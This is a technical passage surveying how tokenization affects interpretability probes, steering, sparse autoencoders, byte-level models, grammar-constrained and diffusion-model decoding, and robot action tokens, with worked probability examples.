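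A monitor can also detect when a model fails to assemble a word from its tokens. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continues much as it would after the intact word. If it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts endings such as "raft", as if a new word had begun with "d". A linear probe on early activations distinguished good from bad reconstructions with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in sentences. Both scores come from comparing only the best and worst fifths of reconstructions, which are easier to separate than the middle cases.

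Even for concepts beyond a single word, the best position to edit when steering can differ between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) steered which rhyme a model would use in the next line. In Gemma-3-27B, editing at the last word of the current line worked in early layers, and editing at the line break worked after about layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, editing at the last word worked in every layer tested, while editing at the line break had no effect. The model families also tokenize line breaks differently, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to tokenization.

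### Few direct tests of steering across tokenizers

Tokens also influence which features an SAE finds. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that residual-stream activations closely resemble those the model produces for the latest token alone. An SAE that reconstructs them must therefore devote much of its dictionary to token identity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the setup, got more than half of their activation from 30 tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes training SAEs on longer chunks of text for this reason.

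A different tokenizer should therefore produce a different SAE dictionary, but there seems to be no published test of SAEs or steering vectors in models that differ only in their tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides fourteen models that could be used for one, with the same architecture, data, training budget and initialization but different tokenizers. Researchers could train SAEs on each model with the same settings and steer the same concept at the last token of the same words.

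There also seem to be no steering or SAE studies of byte-level models, which read and write text as bytes, with a vocabulary of 256 and usually one byte per English letter. The nearest evidence is in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where a byte model formed word-like units without a tokenizer. When it copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the original words.

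The researchers then averaged the byte model's activations within short spans, making the sequence about four times shorter, and ran 7 of the model's 28 layers on the averages. The model's performance hardly changed, while a subword model degraded substantially under the same treatment. That comparison may be unfair, since averaging about four subword tokens can merge several words. Still, the result suggests that an experimenter working with a byte model could edit one vector per word-like span instead of one per byte.

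Byte models would also need different monitoring scores, because their uncertainty is concentrated near the boundaries of these units. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to an eight-letter word, and all the uncertainty is in the first letter. The average of $-\log p$ is 0.69 if the word is one token but $0.69/8\approx0.09$ if it is eight bytes, even though the uncertainty is the same. The maximum is 0.69 in both cases, so it is a better basis for comparison.

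Claims that bytes work better or worse than tokens depend on how researchers measure performance. Wang and colleagues' byte models had lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss for the same training compute. They also used two extra training techniques that the subword models did not. The loss is in bits per byte, which many papers describe as neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't, because untrained models don't tie. If a model spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens,

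$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\log_2 V .$$

An untrained byte model has a loss of $\log_2 256=8$ bits per byte. With Wang and colleagues' subword vocabulary of 49,152 and about four bytes per token, an untrained model has a loss of about 3.9 bits per byte. This lower starting loss favors the subword models, so it can't explain why the byte models reach a lower loss at equal size.

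### Masking text that breaks a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, such as all correctly formed JSON files. Grammar-constrained decoding keeps a token $v$ after the text $y$ only if some valid text begins with $yv$:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(v\mid y)\;\propto\;p(v\mid y)\,\mathbf 1[\,yv\text{ can still become valid}\,].$$

Output from grammar-constrained decoding always follows the grammar if generation finishes. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that checking tokens against the grammar is complicated because a parser reads units such as keywords and operators, while a model's token may cover several of these units or only part of one.

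This mismatch can leave the model with valid text split into tokens it rarely uses. Suppose a model's vocabulary has tokens for "cat", "ca", "r" and "t", and a program fixes the letters "ca" as the start of the output, using the token "ca". In training, "cat" was always one token, so after the separate token "ca" the model always writes "r". It can never produce "cat", even though it gave "cat" a probability of 30% and "ca" only 10% before the program fixed any letters.

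Byte-level sampling solves this by adding up every token sequence that produces the same text. If $S$ is the text so far and $b$ is the next byte,

$$p(b\mid S)=\frac{\text{total probability of token sequences whose text begins with }Sb}{\text{total probability of token sequences whose text begins with }S} .$$

In the example, "t" gets $0.30/0.40=75\%$ and "r" gets 25%. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives an algorithm for computing these probabilities without retraining the model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) organizes the possible sequences in a tree. Generating a whole text this way is slower than generating tokens, but a program can use the method once at the end of the fixed text and then return to ordinary tokens.

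Unusual splits harm some models more than others. When Zheng and colleagues split the input text at random, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Models without instruction training produced garbled text when the input came one character at a time. The researchers think these models took the splits for misspellings and imitated them. The odd tokens in these tests were in the user's message, whereas a mask puts them in the model's own reply, which the model then has to continue in the same style. The instruction-tuned models may therefore do worse under constrained decoding than these results suggest.

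### Why masking is different from conditioning

Even with ordinary tokens, masking one step at a time changes which valid outputs are likely. Suppose a model writes a two-digit setting one digit at a time, and the setting must not exceed 30. Without masking, the model starts with 3 80% of the time and with 2 20% of the time. After a 3, it writes 0 5% of the time and 5 95% of the time. After a 2, it writes 0 or 5 equally often.

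| Output | Unconstrained | Conditioned on a valid output | Masked digit by digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41.7% | 10% |
| 25 | 10% | 41.7% | 10% |
| 30 | 4% | 16.7% | 80% |
| 35 | 76% | 0% | 0% |

Conditioning removes 35 and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 24%. Masking permits the first digit 3, because 30 is valid, and then forces a 0. As a result, 30 becomes by far the most common output, although the model gave it the lowest probability of any valid output. A program that always took the most likely digit would also choose 30.

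The distortion depends on the tokenizer. If every two-digit number had its own token and the four probabilities stayed the same, masking the token for 35 would give exactly the conditioned distribution. Byte-level sampling doesn't help here, because it still chooses one byte at a time and can add steps.

The correct probabilities require looking ahead, as in Nguyen and colleagues' ideal rule for safe actions. Let $h(y)$ be the chance that the model, continuing freely from $y$, produces a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule:

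$$p(v\mid y,\text{valid})=p(v\mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)} .$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.24 at the start and 0.05 after a 3, so the model should start with 3 in $0.8\times0.05/0.24=16.7\%$ of cases.

A formula equivalent to the one in *AdapTrack* (2025) shows which outputs masking favors. If $m_i$ is the share of probability that the mask keeps at step $i$, then

$$p_{\text{mask}}(s)=\frac{p(s)}{\prod_i m_i} .$$

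For 30, this is $0.04/(1\times0.05)=80\%$. Masking boosts an output most when the model wanted to do something forbidden along the way.

### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues analyzed this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They weight each token by its "expected future grammaticality", as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes it, which is $h(yv)$ in the formula above. Computing this exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so their method, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples and improves as it collects more.

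In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the same quantity with a small model called SHIM. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints and record whether each is valid. SHIM learns to predict validity from the parser's current state, any unfinished word and the proposed next token. During generation, it adds the logarithm of its estimate to the score of every token that the mask allows, so the output still follows the grammar.

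The researchers tested SHIM on formulas over binary numbers and on database queries. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, between each method's outputs and the correctly conditioned distribution. SHIM's divergence was 4 to 5 times lower than masking's and about 10 times lower than ASAp's. ASAp did worse than masking on average, presumably because it hadn't collected enough samples. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM is limited because it applies the same correction to any two texts with the same parser state, even if the model would continue them very differently.

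*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place, using a reward for the complete output. This can teach the model to avoid openings that lead to poor endings, but it also changes the model's preferences, which SHIM is designed to preserve.

Masking is enough when any valid JSON file will do, but the distortion matters when the operator cares about the content, because a valid file can still contain an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. The benefit of constraints also varies with the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints well suited to the task helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than they helped Qwen-2.5-32B.

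### Models that fill in text in any order

A masked-diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks. At each step, it predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, and blanks out the rest. It can therefore write the end of a sentence before the beginning.

In an ordinary language model, each position has access only to earlier ones, so researchers often compute a steering vector at the last token of the prompt. In a masked-diffusion model, every position has access to the whole prompt, so *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also tries computing the vector at earlier positions. It computes the vector from a single pass over the prompt and applies it throughout generation.

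*DLM-Scope* (2026) trains SAEs on diffusion language models and steers them by adding a feature's direction at every denoising step. The edit can apply to all positions or only to those the model is updating. Editing all positions also changes how the model represents text it has already written. If the sampler never revises finished positions, later edits can't change the tokens there, whereas a continuous flow policy can revise every value until the last step.

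Constraints are harder to enforce because the model can fill several blanks at once, choosing each independently, much like Yi and colleagues' discrete regression head. Suppose it must write a matching pair of brackets. It assigns probabilities of 60% to "(" and 40% to "[" in the first position, and 30% to ")" and 70% to "]" in the second. If it chooses independently, the brackets match only $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.7=46\%$ of the time. Masking each position separately doesn't help, because each of these symbols appears in some valid pair.

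*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) samples the blanks jointly instead. In the example, it would pick "()" with probability $0.18/0.46=39\%$ and "[]" with 61%. A finite automaton, a checker with a fixed number of states, makes this calculation efficient even for long texts. The sampling is exact for the model's predictions at one step, but over many steps the results need not match the distribution from conditioning the whole process on producing a valid text.

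Finite automata can't check brackets nested to any depth, which JSON and most programming languages allow. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) handles these languages by checking whether the remaining gaps can be filled to produce valid output. If the model proposes a closing bracket two places after "for (", for example, the program checks whether some valid C++ file fits that pattern. The method consistently improved both syntactic and functional correctness. Like an ordinary grammar mask, though, it checks only that a valid completion exists, which the model may be unlikely to write. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) also enforces context-free grammars in diffusion models.

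### What carries over to robot actions

The findings about split words apply most directly to a robot's instructions. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2 7B, the model in which Busigin and Pinter found where split words are assembled. If an object's name is split into several tokens, the last one is the natural place to probe or edit it. Training on robot data may have changed how this works, so it is worth checking in OpenVLA first.

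Masking also distorts robot actions. OpenVLA writes seven tokens per movement, so a rule that links several coordinates can make an unlikely movement common, just as masking made 30 common in the example. Even a rule about one coordinate causes distortion if that coordinate depends on earlier ones, because masking leaves the probabilities of the earlier coordinates unchanged when they should reflect the rule.

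Lee and colleagues' mask for π0-FAST, which ensures that each chunk has the right number of coefficients, resembles a grammar mask. When few tokens remain, it can force the policy to use long tokens to which it assigns low probability. The mask depends only on how many tokens and coefficients are left, so a correction like SHIM's might be easy to learn from the policy's own samples, though nobody seems to have tried this.

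Unusual splits are a problem for FAST tokens but not for binned tokens, which can encode each movement in only one way. When Chan and Kao insert tokens, the resulting sequence may split a movement in a way that was rare in π0-FAST's training data.

The arithmetic results have no close counterpart in binned actions, because each binned token stands for a complete coordinate value and an error of one bin barely changes the movement. The tokens of a long number carry different place values, so an error in one token can change the result by thousands.

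Corrections for rules about the physical world are also much harder to learn. SHIM can get its training labels automatically because a parser can check whether an output is valid from the text alone, whereas checking whether a robot's movement will end safely requires more information than its commands contain.
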